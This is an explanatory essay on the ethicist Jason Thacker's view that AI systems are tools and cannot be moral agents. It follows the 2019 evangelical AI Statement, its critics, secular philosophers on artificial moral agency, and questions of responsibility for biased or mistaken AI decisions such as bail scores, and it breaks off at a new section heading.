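# Jason Thacker on moral responsibility, machine agency and autonomous weapons

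## Who is Jason Thacker, and where has he set out his view?

Jason Thacker is a Southern Baptist ethicist who teaches at Boyce College in Louisville, Kentucky, and writes on technology, human dignity and bioethics. He holds that an AI system is a tool and cannot be a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and deserve praise or blame for what it does. He therefore thinks the people who develop and use the system remain answerable to God and to one another for its results, no matter how many decisions they hand over to it. He accepts some military uses of AI, provided that people remain answerable in this way.

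Thacker has developed this view mostly within the institutions of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, with 12.3 million members (Lockwood 2026, *Southern Baptists’ new leader denies ‘systematic’ cover-up of abuse*). The convention has its own seminaries, its own publisher, Lifeway, and a public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which lobbies on moral questions and writes teaching material for churches. The ERLC's trustees elected a new president, Evan Lenow, in April 2026 (Barkley 2026, *ERLC trustees name Evan Lenow next president*). At the convention's annual meeting in June 2025, delegates voted 3,744 to 2,819 against abolishing the commission, according to The Baptist Paper's *Southern Baptists defeat motion to abolish the ERLC*. Because so many delegates wanted to abolish it, an ERLC document on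 AI is weak evidence of what Southern Baptists in general believe. A resolution is better evidence because the convention itself votes on it. The convention adopted a resolution on AI in 2023, which *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (Waggoner 2026) calls the first denominational statement on the subject.

Thacker has worked at the ERLC since 2014, according to *Jason Thacker*, his Boyce College faculty profile. He was the commission's creative director and an associate research fellow when he wrote about AI weapons in 2018, and still held both posts when his book on AI came out in 2020. He later became its chair of research in technology ethics and director of its Research Institute, the titles listed in Radical's *Jason Thacker*. He began teaching part-time at Boyce, the undergraduate college of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, in autumn 2021 and joined its faculty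 in June 2023. The seminary's president, Albert Mohler, singled out his "cutting-edge work on artificial intelligence" in remarks that the Biblical Recorder printed.

As of mid-2026, he is assistant professor of philosophy and ethics at Boyce. He also remains at the ERLC, as director of the Research Institute and senior fellow in bioethics. The ERLC's biography, *Jason Thacker*, lists the fellowship's subjects as abortion, reproductive technology and end-of-life decisions, so AI is no longer his named field there, though he still writes about it. The undated biography includes his books on technology but describes him as a doctoral candidate; he has since finished his PhD at Southern Seminary. His best-known texts on AI therefore predate his doctorate, and they read more like guidance for churches than like philosophy.

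### The 2018 essay and the 2019 Statement

The earliest of the main texts is *Rumors of AI Wars*, an opinion essay Thacker published on November 2, 2018 in Christianity Today, the best-known American evangelical magazine. He was responding to a dispute at Google, where thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used software to search drone video for possible targets. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Thacker thought the protesters had sensed something true about the worth of every human life, including an enemy's, but he argued that work on such tools should continue, with human beings responsible for how they are used.

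Five months later, on April 11, 2019, the ERLC released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" (the 2019 Statement) at an event in Washington. Thacker had begun the project under Russell Moore, then the commission's president, who said at the time that technology and AI kept him awake at night more than any other issue. Accounts of the drafting differ a little. Religion News Service's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence* credits Thacker with developing the five-page text, with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), reporting on the launch, attributes it to a group of experts, and Boyce College calls him project leader and lead drafter. Thacker clearly shaped the document, but its wording can't be attributed to him alone, because other people signed it and some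 of them helped write it.

The Statement has a preamble and twelve articles. In each article, the signers affirm something, deny something, and cite Bible passages in support. An explainer that the ERLC published at the launch lists the subjects: the image of God, AI as technology, the relationship of AI and humanity, medicine, bias, sexuality, work, data and privacy, security, war, public policy, and the future of AI. In Article 3, which is typical, the signers affirm the use of AI to inform and aid human moral decisions, and deny that people may hand "our moral accountability or responsibilities" over to any AI, present or future. This form suits a church document because prospective signers can compare each sentence with what they already believe. It is less helpful to someone who has a decision to make, because most practical problems fall between what the signers affirm and what they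 deny.

The ERLC counted more than 60 signatories at the release, and Christianity Today counted about 65. By 2026, Waggoner put the number at over 70. The signatories included J.D. Greear, who was then the SBC's president, and several of his predecessors, as well as the pastor Matt Chandler and the theologians Wayne Grudem, Michael Horton and Richard Mouw. Christianity Today's editor in chief also signed, as the magazine disclosed in its report.

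That report nonetheless carried some of the sharper early criticism. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, called the Statement "a pioneering move" but thought it stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed the text before publication, liked its restraint but found it "anemic" on how human sin affects the building of AI. He also wanted a positive picture of what the technology could do for society. Michael Paulus, who teaches information studies at Seattle Pacific University, wished the Statement were more diverse and inclusive, "theologically as well as technologically". In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor, said the Statement lacked input from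 technologists and paid too little attention to the jobs that automation might destroy. His complaint about input seems overstated, since Parker reviewed the text and Religion News Service mentions the involvement of technology experts. The critics do agree, however, that the Statement is thin on technical detail.

A more pointed objection came from the scientist Joshua Swamidass in the *Wall Street Journal*. If only humans may make moral decisions, he asked, what becomes of a self-driving car that must choose between swerving and hitting a pedestrian? He feared that the Statement might hold back technology that saves lives. Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, answered him in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019). On Bartlett's reading, the people who program the car make the moral decision in advance and remain to blame if it turns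 out badly. The wording of Article 3 supports Bartlett, since it forbids people to give their responsibility away but does not forbid a car to brake or steer by itself. But Bartlett also concedes that with current AI it is often unclear who is responsible, and Article 3 contains no rule for working that out.

The war article also drew support from a writer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, who urged all evangelicals to adopt its position and to lead the campaign against autonomous weapons.

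At the end of 2019, Thacker reported in ERLC's *Nine months later* that the text had received over 80 mentions in major media outlets and that university professors, some at secular institutions, had assigned it to their students. He said most of the critical feedback concerned issues that the short document had left out. Some of the most significant criticism was that its theology was too narrow and not ecumenical enough. He replied that this was "by design", because the drafters were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals, let alone all Christians, and wanted to add one perspective to a conversation among people of every faith and none.

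This is a fair enough answer to Paulus's theological point, since a confessional document has to state religious beliefs. But it leaves Thacker with a difficulty in all his work on AI, because he also wants to persuade engineers and officials who do not share those beliefs and would need another reason to accept a premise from Genesis.

### The books and the later texts

The Christian publisher Zondervan published *The Age of AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* on March 3, 2020. Thacker told Baptist Press that he wrote it because churches lacked a coherent framework for the subject, and in Southern Seminary's *2 things to know about AI and the church* he presented it as the kind of overview he recommends to busy pastors. Its chapters cover the self, medicine, the family, work, war, privacy and the prospect of human-level AI. John Dyer's review, DTS Voice's *The Age of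 AI*, accurately describes the book as expanding on the ideas of the 2019 Statement for a popular audience and drawing more on futurists and technology news than earlier works in its field. Dyer also rightly notes that it often sets out an issue and then urges readers toward wisdom where they might have hoped for a specific rule.

Two more books followed from B&H, Lifeway's book publisher. *Following Jesus in a Digital Age* (2022) is again for ordinary churchgoers. *The Digital Public Square* (2023), which Thacker edited, collects academic essays on Christian ethics in a technological society. His own chapter is titled "Simply a Tool? Toward a Christian Philosophy of Technology", and the question mark signals a change in how he talks about technology.

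In 2018 Thacker wrote that AI is "neither good nor bad", a God-given tool for people to use wisely. The 2019 Statement denied that the *use* of AI is morally neutral, which is compatible with his 2018 view, and his 2020 book still held that AI is not good or evil in itself. But *Defining Humanity Down* (Thacker, 2024), an article in the *Journal of Christian Legal Thought*, argues that "AI is not a neutral tool". He takes the reason from the media theorist Neil Postman, who held that every tool biases its user toward seeing the world in a certain way, so that to a person with a hammer everything looks like a nail. Thacker adds that to a person with powerful AI, humanity begins to look like a machine. He repeats the argument in an undated essay, written after September 2024, for the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE).

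None of this makes the tool an agent. The 2024 article also calls AI systems "mere objects" that do not know or understand what they are doing. But a tool that pushes its users in some direction complicates the older view that a good or bad outcome depends only on the user's heart, and it shifts some attention to the tool's designers.

The latest texts take the same position. A practical guide for churches that the ERLC issued in 2025 builds on the 2019 Statement and the 2023 resolution. In April 2026 Lifeway gathered pastors, professors and denominational officials at its headquarters, and in June it published the resulting *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry*, with Thacker as principal drafter. It was prompted partly by a Lifeway survey in which 61% of Protestant churchgoers said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, while 10% of pastors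 described themselves as regular users of AI and another 32% said they were experimenting with it. The Brentwood Statement covers sermons, counseling and church administration, but not war or criminal justice. Its view of agency matches that of the 2019 Statement. It says that AI tools "are not moral subjects" and that ministers are responsible before God and others for how they use them. Thacker also gave a long interview in 2026, Reformed Forum's *Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, which discusses AI companions, the wish to escape death through technology, and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI.

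### The basic concepts

Thacker's position rests on a handful of terms, some from theology and some from moral philosophy.

The **image of God** is the Christian doctrine, from Genesis 1:26–27, that every human being reflects God and so has equal dignity. Christians disagree about what the image consists in. Thacker's 2024 article reviews three traditional answers: the power of reason, the capacity for relationships, and the task of ruling the earth on God's behalf. He thinks each contains some truth, but each ties dignity to an ability that some people lack because of age, illness or disability. He therefore prefers a fourth answer, that the image is a status God gives to every biological human being and that no loss of capacity can remove.

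A **moral agent** can act for moral reasons and earn praise or blame. A cashier who hands back an overpayment because keeping it would be stealing is a moral agent, but a vending machine that returns the same coins is not. The ERLC's 2019 explainer summarizes the Statement but also, confusingly, calls self-driving cars "artificial moral agents", a phrase from machine ethics. There the phrase covers machines whose behavior raises moral questions, and it need not imply that anyone could blame the car.

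People often don't distinguish **moral responsibility** from **accountability**, and neither does Article 3. Suppose a restaurant serves undercooked chicken while its owner is on holiday. The cook, who ignored the thermometer, is morally responsible, which means deserving blame. The owner hired and trained the cook with care and did nothing wrong, but she is accountable, which means she still has to give the health inspector an explanation and compensate the sick customers. A company can likewise owe an explanation and a remedy for what its software did even if nobody in the company deserves blame.

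The **just war tradition** is the body of thought on when war is permissible and how combatants may fight it, including their duty to spare civilians. Similarly, a police officer may use force to stop a gunman but may not fire through a crowd of shoppers to do it. In his 2018 essay, Thacker traces the tradition to Augustine of Hippo's reading of Romans 13:4. He names two just causes, protecting peace and punishing the wicked, and cites the nuclear bomb as an example of a weapon too indiscriminate to use.

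An **autonomous weapon** selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A person steers a remotely piloted drone, as a child steers a toy car, but an autonomous weapon works more like a robot vacuum cleaner, which finds its own way around the room after its owner presses the button. Project Maven, the program behind Thacker's 2018 essay, used software to report possible targets to analysts. It was not an autonomous weapon, because people decided what to do about those targets.

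## Why does Thacker hold that an AI system cannot be a moral agent?

Thacker has not set out his reasons as a formal argument, but his texts and the 2019 Statement together support one that runs like this:

1. God made human beings alone in his image and gave them dominion over the rest of creation.
2. Moral agency belongs to beings with that status.
3. An AI system is a human artifact, so it is among the things people rule and does not share their status.
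4. God gives the status freely and does not award it for ability, so no increase in ability can earn it.
5. Therefore no AI system, however capable, will ever be a moral agent.

The premises about creation come from the Statement's opening articles. In Article 1, which the ERLC quotes in its explainer, the signers deny that people should ever use technology to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone. In Article 2 they call AI a demonstration of "the unique creative abilities of human beings", which credits a clever machine to the people who made it. Neither quotation mentions moral agency, and someone could accept Article 1's rule about how people ought to use technology while thinking that a machine might one day become an agent. The signers reject that possibility in Article 3 by asserting that technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity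 for moral agency or responsibility", a line that Bartlett quoted in Mind Matters.

In *What Does the Bible Say about Technology?*, a passage adapted from *The Age of AI* (2020), Thacker makes the same point through the story of Cain and Abel. He writes, "The world itself did not sin. Our tools did not rebel. We did." Both brothers used tools for farming and tending animals, but Cain then used his God-given strength and abilities to kill Abel.

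The story shows well enough that a person who misuses a hoe or a sword is to blame. It is weaker on AI, because a hoe does nothing until someone swings it. Thacker notes this difference later in the same passage, where he writes that AI can perform tasks "with or without our involvement", whereas the printing press needed a human operator. He doesn't explain why his conclusion about the hoe should also apply to a machine that works alone.

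Thacker uses "tool" very broadly, which is part of the difficulty. His 2022 book defines technology as anything people create to aid or augment their work, from a shovel to a smartphone. Calling AI a tool in this sense means only that people made it for their own purposes. That can't rule out agency by itself, since Thacker believes that God made human beings for a purpose too. In 2024 he used the Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann's distinction between "someone" and "something" to make the stronger claim that a person is a subject, while a machine is an object and never becomes anything else.

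### Does he think technology is neutral?

In the 2020 passage, Thacker calls technology "amoral", since it is not evil in itself, but also "not morally neutral, because it influences and changes us". He already held both ideas then, so his move from "neither good nor bad" in his 2018 essay for Christianity Today, through the 2019 Statement, to "not a neutral tool" in 2024 does not necessarily show a change of mind.

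By 2022 Thacker was drawing on Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant theologian, to deepen the idea of influence. In *The Technological Society*, written in the 1950s, Ellul argued that modern life runs on "technique", a drive toward efficiency that reaches far beyond machines. In *Examining our relationship with technology with godly eyes*, an excerpt from *Following Jesus in a Digital Age* published by Texan Online, Thacker agrees with Ellul that technology is not "merely an isolated tool". He gives the example of the map on his phone, which he uses even to drive home from the office because it shows him the traffic. He no longer has to know road names or landmarks.

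In a 2023 conversation, Mere Fidelity's *The Age of AI with Jason Thacker*, Thacker placed himself between instrumentalism and determinism. Instrumentalists hold that a technology is only what its users make of it, as in the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Thacker likes that this view keeps people accountable for what they do with machines, but he thinks it obscures how machines shape their users. Determinists hold that technology advances by a logic of its own. According to Thacker, Ellul thought that little short of a nuclear war or a miracle could stop that advance. Thacker finds this "a tad too far" because individuals and societies still have some power to curb technology.

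One of the hosts, the theologian Alastair Roberts, pressed Thacker on whether people are really *using* AI. Roberts said that nobody decided to adopt the car and then build a whole society around it, and that once such a tendency takes hold, no human agency can match it. Thacker called the point very important. When Roberts asked how people could recover their freedom, Thacker said he wished he had a simple answer.

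Thacker's later view is mostly compatible with his earlier one. He can say that AI shapes its users and still deny that it bears any guilt. A supermarket display of sweets beside the checkout is not neutral, since it makes shoppers buy more of them, but nobody thinks the display is guilty. His emphasis has changed, though. In 2018 he wrote as though wise use were all that mattered, and by 2023 he was complaining about Christians who just list the good and bad uses of a technology and try to maximize the good.

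Thacker may also have changed his mind on one detail. In 2020 he thought that God could redeem even a technology that someone had created for evil, but the notes to a later podcast from the Center for Hebraic Thought list a segment called "Some tools don't have good uses". Even a tool with no good use, such as a thumbscrew, is still not to blame for the harm people do with it.

### Does the image of God rule out machine agency?

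The argument is weakest where it ties moral agency to the image of God. In Radical's *Why Christians Should Care about Artificial Intelligence*, Thacker says this status does not depend on "our utility or function". It therefore works well as the basis of dignity, since a machine does not gain dignity by reasoning brilliantly.

Moral agency, unlike the image of God, depends on ability. On Thacker's view, a newborn baby fully bears the image, yet nobody blames her for anything, so bearing the image is not enough to make someone a moral agent. It is also unclear why agency should require the image. In 2024, Thacker connected agency with the view that the image consists in ruling the earth on God's behalf. He said this view "rightly emphasizes" human moral responsibility, but he rejected it as a definition of the image. Agency is then tied to a function, and a machine's lack of the image does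 not explain why it could never perform that function.

The Bible complicates the argument that moral agency requires the image of God. An essay in Christianity Today warns against treating moral accountability as what sets humans apart, because Scripture mentions "other morally accountable beings in the universe". The reference is to 1 Corinthians 6:3, where Paul tells his readers that they will judge angels. Genesis 1 ascribes the image of God to human beings and does not mention angels. If an angel can deserve judgment without bearing the image, then moral agency does not require it. Thacker could reply that God made the angels accountable and that people cannot do the same for machines. This reply is consistent, but it relies on a limit to human power rather than on the image of God.

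Thacker's better argument is that AI tools do not know what they are doing, which he supports with Spaemann's remark that a computer "does not know it is thinking". A thing that doesn't know what it is doing can hardly do it for a moral reason. This argument doesn't rely on Genesis. However, its conclusion depends on facts about particular machines, and Thacker wants an answer that covers every machine anyone will ever build.

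Thacker also argues that human beings are spiritual as well as material, so human-level AI is "likely not even possible". In 2023 he told Mere Fidelity that machines had long since passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He still thought that his children, then six and four, had a general intelligence that no machine would ever reach. In 2024 he classed every existing system as "narrow", meaning good for specific uses only, but a single model can now write software, prove theorems and draft a sermon. If the theory is that machines lack general ability because they have no souls, their growing general ability counts against it, though it does not show that they understand anything.

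### Swamidass and the Statement's defenders

Joshua Swamidass, whose worry about self-driving cars Bartlett answered, raised the deeper question of whether a computer could have a mind in the same Wall Street Journal article (2019). He wrote as an evangelical who had worked with AI for more than 15 years, including on why drugs become toxic, and he agreed that AI at that time was mindless. But the signers had written that "God alone has the power to create life", and he thought this seemed to make artificial minds either impossible or immoral. He pointed out that Christians do not take the phrase to forbid having children or making new viruses in a laboratory. Since the human mind is somehow linked to electrical activity in the brain, he considered the question of computer minds open. He would have preferred a list of questions to a far-reaching statement of convictions.

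He also criticized the process. The Statement's format resembles that of the 1974 Lausanne Covenant, which 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process, but most of the Statement's signatories were conservative American Protestants and almost none had expertise in AI. As an example of the harm this could do, he noted that the signers call informed consent "requisite", although ethics rules let researchers waive it for some important medical studies. In a companion note, *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence*, Swamidass (2019) quoted a colleague who feared that a knee-jerk response, made before engaging with the science, would produce superficial theology.

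Bartlett replied in Mind Matters that the signers did not need expertise in AI because they had said almost nothing about the technology. They were restating what humans and machines are, which he thinks no technical advance can change. His colleague Jay Richards, in Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed*, shared the signers' doubt that computers can become conscious moral agents. He also praised them for making their theology explicit in a debate where people rarely examine their metaphysical commitments.

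Richards has a point, since someone who takes the mind to be nothing but computation also starts from a premise that no experiment has established. But stating a premise openly does not support it. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* mocked the idea of taking guidance on AI from a book "written thousands of years" ago, and nothing in the argument from Genesis would persuade a reader who shares that view. Bartlett's defense also has a drawback, because if the Statement makes no claims about technology, evidence about technology can't support it any more than it can count against it.

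### What secular philosophers conclude

Philosophers can reach the same conclusion about present machines without appealing to God. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, count a bacterium as having the most basic form of agency because it moves toward food and away from harm, adjusting as conditions change. They argue that AI systems lack even this, because designers fix in advance what the systems pursue. Full autonomy requires much more, including the ability to set one's own goals and question one's own values. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, with values that others imposed on them, except that the systems cannot reflect on and revise those values at all.

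On the standard view that Formosa and his co-authors describe, a moral agent must also be able to deliberate rationally and recognize moral requirements, and both abilities depend on consciousness. A bear that steals food from campers is conscious and has a goal, but it deserves no blame because it cannot understand that stealing is wrong.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They describe language models as purely reactive and unable to adapt to new contexts, which fits a 2023 chatbot better than a current AI agent that works on a software project for hours and changes its plan when a step fails. Their point about imposed values is less dated, since developers still train a system's aims into it.

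Formosa and colleagues also use a scale from the philosopher James Moor that helps with the ERLC's odd description of self-driving cars as "artificial moral agents". Moor distinguishes four levels, and toasters can illustrate most of them:

- An *ethical impact agent* does things that matter morally, like a toaster that burns someone's hand.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has a moral concern built into its design, like a toaster with a light that warns when it is too hot to touch.
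- An *explicit ethical agent* would turn on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people.
- A *full ethical agent* would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as adult humans do.

The ERLC was writing about cars that engineers program to respond in a certain way when a crash is unavoidable. Such a car is a device carrying out a programmed response, and calling it an agent in that sense does not contradict Article 3.

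The case for machine agency starts from how people blame. They excuse the bear, even though it is conscious, because it cannot respond to moral reasons. Suppose a machine could notice, in situations nobody had prepared it for, that it was about to break a promise or injure someone, and could change course for that reason. It would have the ability the bear lacks, and on this view it would not need an inner life as well. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, adds that people are good at judging who is a moral agent even though they do not know who is conscious. Since one could reply that people do know this about one another, he rests his case on non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish.

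There is still a decent reply to him. Consciousness could be essential to moral agency even if people can recognize moral agents without knowing that it is. People told gold from brass for thousands of years without knowing about atomic numbers, yet its atomic number is what makes it gold.

But Gudmunsen requires autonomy and intentional states, such as beliefs and aims, as well as the ability to respond to moral reasons. He imagines a machine that responds to moral reasons but takes its moral judgments from others, like an employee who treats customers fairly only because the manual says so, and concludes that it would not be responsible for what it does. Most designed systems fail his test because their designers' choices leave them without autonomy. This comes close to Thacker's premise that AI is a human artifact, but Gudmunsen sees design as an obstacle that engineers might get around,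 most promisingly by letting artificial agents evolve.

Jen Semler defends a similar position in her Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). She imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ who speaks English and gets along with people, but whose brain might turn out to be made of gummy worms. She says intuition may fail in such a case, so people need a theory of what moral agency requires. In her journal article *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she argues that a being could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious.

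Yet Semler denies that existing AI systems are moral agents. She argues that they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally, whereas Gudmunsen thinks many artificial systems already have states that play the right role. Semler also concludes that delegating moral decisions to AI is wrong even when its outputs are accurate, because this turns what should be a moral action into mere behavior. Her practical advice is therefore close to Article 3, though she does not rely on Genesis to reach it.

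These secular philosophers agree with Thacker that no present AI system is a moral agent, but they do not share his view that none ever could be. Gudmunsen and Semler both think that artificial moral agents are possible in principle, and Formosa and colleagues leave room for a limited kind. Unlike Thacker, they also separate agency from worth. They suggest that a machine without consciousness might make moral decisions and still have no interests that anyone could harm. Someone could therefore accept Article 12, in which the signers deny that AI will ever equal human beings in worth, and still believe in machine agency.

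### Thacker's recent statements

Thacker has apparently not answered these arguments at length or written much about AI agents. His conclusion is now common among Southern Baptists. It appears in the Brentwood Statement, and *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026) reported in November that the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions was reminding believers that AI is a tool.

Thacker has come closest to discussing machine consciousness in his essay for the NAE, which opens with the "reason" feature that OpenAI introduced in September 2024. The word and the light bulb icon beside it troubled him because people already talk about their minds as software and their faults as glitches. He treats the question of whether machines will "wake up" as part of the same bad habit of speech. His concern is sensible, since a button marked "reason" doesn't show whether the system is reasoning.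 But Thacker doesn't say what evidence would bear on that question.

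## Who is answerable when an AI system judges wrongly or unfairly?

If a machine cannot deserve blame, only people can be at fault when an AI system wrongly denies someone a loan or keeps him in jail. Thacker and the signers of the 2019 Statement are clear about that, but much less clear about which people are at fault. Several groups are usually involved in a single decision. One company builds the system, a bank or a court buys it, an official acts on its results, and a government agency has the job of overseeing them all.

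### Taking a machine's advice and handing it responsibility

Under Article 3, people may use AI to inform a decision but may not hand over responsibility to it, however well it judges. Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the evangelicals who issued the principles welcome AI as an aid to moral decisions because its work with data "often mimics or exceeds human ability". A judge may therefore consult software that predicts better than she does, as long as she doesn't use its prediction as an excuse. Similarly, an accountant who lets software fill in a client's tax return is still answerable to the client if the return is wrong.

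The ERLC explainer quotes the signers as denying that people "can or should cede" their responsibilities to AI. Whether people can do this and whether they should are separate questions. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation on her screen is still responsible for the refusals, so in one sense she can't cede her responsibility. But she can neglect it, and the signers think she shouldn't. They don't specify how much checking is enough, and she can't redo every calculation if she handles 200 applications a day.

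### Bias and the people who put it there

In Article 5, the signers expect AI to be "inherently subject to bias" because human beings create it. In the full text, reprinted in the ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), they ask for continual human oversight to reduce or remove such biases. They also hope that AI will expose bias in human decisions. For example, a bank might discover from its old loan files that its staff had been refusing women who earned as much as the men they accepted.

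The day after the launch, Thacker discussed a real case in Christianity Today's *Artificial Intelligence Favors the Powerful. But It Doesn’t Have To* (2019). The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had just sued Facebook, alleging that its algorithms for housing ads discriminated by race, gender and religion. Thacker treated the case as a chance to study such injustices and improve the tools, but did not discuss who at Facebook was to blame.

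Thacker is right that bias comes from people, but those people aren't always the developers. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. It wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than it did white people, and wrongly rated white people as low risk more often than it did Black people. The program's owner rejects many of the criticisms. Susienka points out that more data won't necessarily solve the problem, because the more widespread an injustice has been, the more likely a system is to learn it from the records. Some of the bias may come from the police officers and judges who made those records long before the software existed.

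Somebody also has to choose which mistakes a system should avoid. Susienka imagines a bank that designs its credit score to keep out risky borrowers, even though this will also turn away some people who would have repaid. Thacker (2023), in *Ethics in the age of AI*, reasonably complains that companies settle such questions with vague principles. When Google promises to "be socially beneficial", he asks who will benefit and who decides. He wants business leaders to love their neighbors, which may mean giving up profits or refusing to use a technology that could hurt people. A bank that took this seriously would care about the customers it wrongly refuses, but it still wouldn't know how many wrongful refusals to accept. It couldn't eliminate them without leaving some other borrowers with debts they can't repay.

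### Police and government use

In Article 9 the signers accept AI in policing, intelligence and surveillance, but reject uses that "dehumanize, depersonalize, or harm" people. In Article 11 they say that governments and companies may not use it to violate God-given rights. The full text adds that nobody should ever give an AI, however advanced, the authority to govern. A court that followed this rule could not let software refuse bail by itself, because refusing bail is an exercise of state power. A bank has no such power, so its loan decisions fall only under more general rules such as Article 3. The signers also want the public to help shape AI policy, so that developers and governments don't set the norms alone.

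Thacker uses facial recognition as his example of good and bad government use of technology. In the 2020 passage about Cain's tools, he writes that China, Russia, North Korea and Egypt have used it to control political dissidents, but that it can also identify criminals, stop terrorist threats, and let customers at a KFC in China pay by smiling at a camera. In his 2019 article in Christianity Today, he describes how China tracks the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the west of the country, and insists that rulers are accountable to God for how they rule.

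The example works well for deliberate abuse, since similar cameras can serve good or bad purposes depending on the people in charge. It is less helpful for honest mistakes. Suppose police officers use facial recognition to find a bank robber, which Thacker would approve of, and arrest a man who looks like him. Their purpose was good, but somebody still has to answer for the arrest.

### A wrong score in a bail hearing

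Suppose police arrest a warehouse worker named Daniel for shoplifting. A judge must decide whether to release him until his trial, and the court's software rates him as likely to miss it. The software has learned from old records that people who move frequently tend not to turn up. Daniel has moved twice this year, but only to live closer to work, and he would have come to court. The judge keeps him in jail for six weeks, and Daniel loses his job.

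| | What they knew | What they could control | What they owed Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | The score was less reliable for people who had just moved | The training data, the tests and the manual | Careful testing and a clear warning |
| **County that bought the software** | The warning in the manual | Whether to use the score, and how to train judges | A check on local cases and a quick way to appeal |
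| **Judge** | Daniel's score and his file, which mentioned his steady job | The decision itself | A judgment about him in particular |
| **State regulator** | Courts were using such scores | Rules on testing and record-keeping | Standards that it actually enforced |

If the county never passed on the warning and the judge never opened the file, most of the blame falls on them. But if the developer had known about the weakness and left it out of the manual, the developer would deserve much more of the blame and the county much less. If the regulator had ignored fifty complaints about the same software, it would share the blame. And if everyone had tested, warned and checked carefully, but the software had failed in a way nobody had reason to look for, perhaps nobody would deserve blame.

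Thacker's principle is compatible with all these verdicts. It stops the judge from blaming the computer, which is useful because officials may be tempted to do so, but it doesn't divide responsibility between her and the other three. The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023, which the ERLC guide also reprints, has the same limit. Its supporters called on leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with great care. This covers everyone in Daniel's case but doesn't help decide which of them is answerable.

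### The responsibility gap

When a learning system causes harm that nobody could foresee or control, it may be unfair to blame anyone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. A toaster's maker can predict what the toaster will do, but a system that keeps learning can start behaving in ways that neither its developer nor its user expects. Khomkhunsorn (2025) quotes him in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* as saying that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or give up its usual way of assigning responsibility.

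Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, describes the reasoning behind such gaps, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible, and current AI systems are not moral agents.
2. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could control and foresee it.
3. Because AI systems act with some independence, people sometimes cannot control or foresee what they do.
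4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that AI systems cause.

Thacker firmly believes the first premise. He has also accepted much of the third, because the Brentwood Statement, which he drafted for Lifeway in 2026, concedes that technology has "unintended consequences that cannot always be foreseen". So he must either reject the second premise or admit that there are gaps.

Köhler's solution is to treat AI like the other instruments people use. He grants that AI systems are simple agents that pursue goals under human supervision. But so are animals, and people already know how to assign responsibility for what animals do. A farmer who sends a dog to round up sheep can't foresee its every move, but if he knew it snapped at strangers, he is to blame when it bites a walker. The comparison suggests that a person needs only general control over an instrument and a general idea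 of its risks to be responsible for what it does. It still leaves some gaps in responsibility, because the farmer might not deserve any blame if the dog had been gentle for ten years.

Khomkhunsorn would not call this last case a gap. Suppose a careful driver hits a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. The driver meant no harm, was not negligent and could not have prevented the accident, so there is no blame to assign. Khomkhunsorn worries more about accountability, because people who rely on a machine may stop seeing its decisions as their own and feel no need to explain them.

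Institutions can address that in advance, even though nobody can assign blame for a mistake before it happens. Before using the score, the county could name an official who must explain any rating within two days, arrange a new hearing if the rating looks wrong, and compensate people for lost wages. Daniel could then go to that official, whether or not anyone had done wrong.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, thinks that responsibility gaps exist but matter less than people suppose. Gogoshin considers blame to have been flawed even before AI, because it often does harm and it is doubtful whether anyone truly deserves it. Its main benefits are encouraging responsible behavior and reducing wrongdoing, and Gogoshin argues that AI threatens neither. Gogoshin's priorities are right, since punishing the judge wouldn't give Daniel his six weeks back. But a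 developer that expects no blame has one less reason to test its product, so fines or lawsuits would have to provide more of the incentive.

Köhler's reply fits Thacker's view best, because both men treat AI as something people use and hold the user responsible. The dog is also a better comparison than Cain's tools, since a dog can move on its own. Thacker would dislike calling an AI system an agent, but he could accept the comparison without the word. He couldn't easily accept Gogoshin's doubts about blame, because in Article 3 the signers expect God to judge people for what they and their tools do.

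That expectation is stricter than Köhler's comparison, because the signers make no exception for a careful developer whose software does something nobody could have foreseen. Thacker could soften it by saying that such a developer is accountable but not to blame.

### Should a person decide even when the machine is right?

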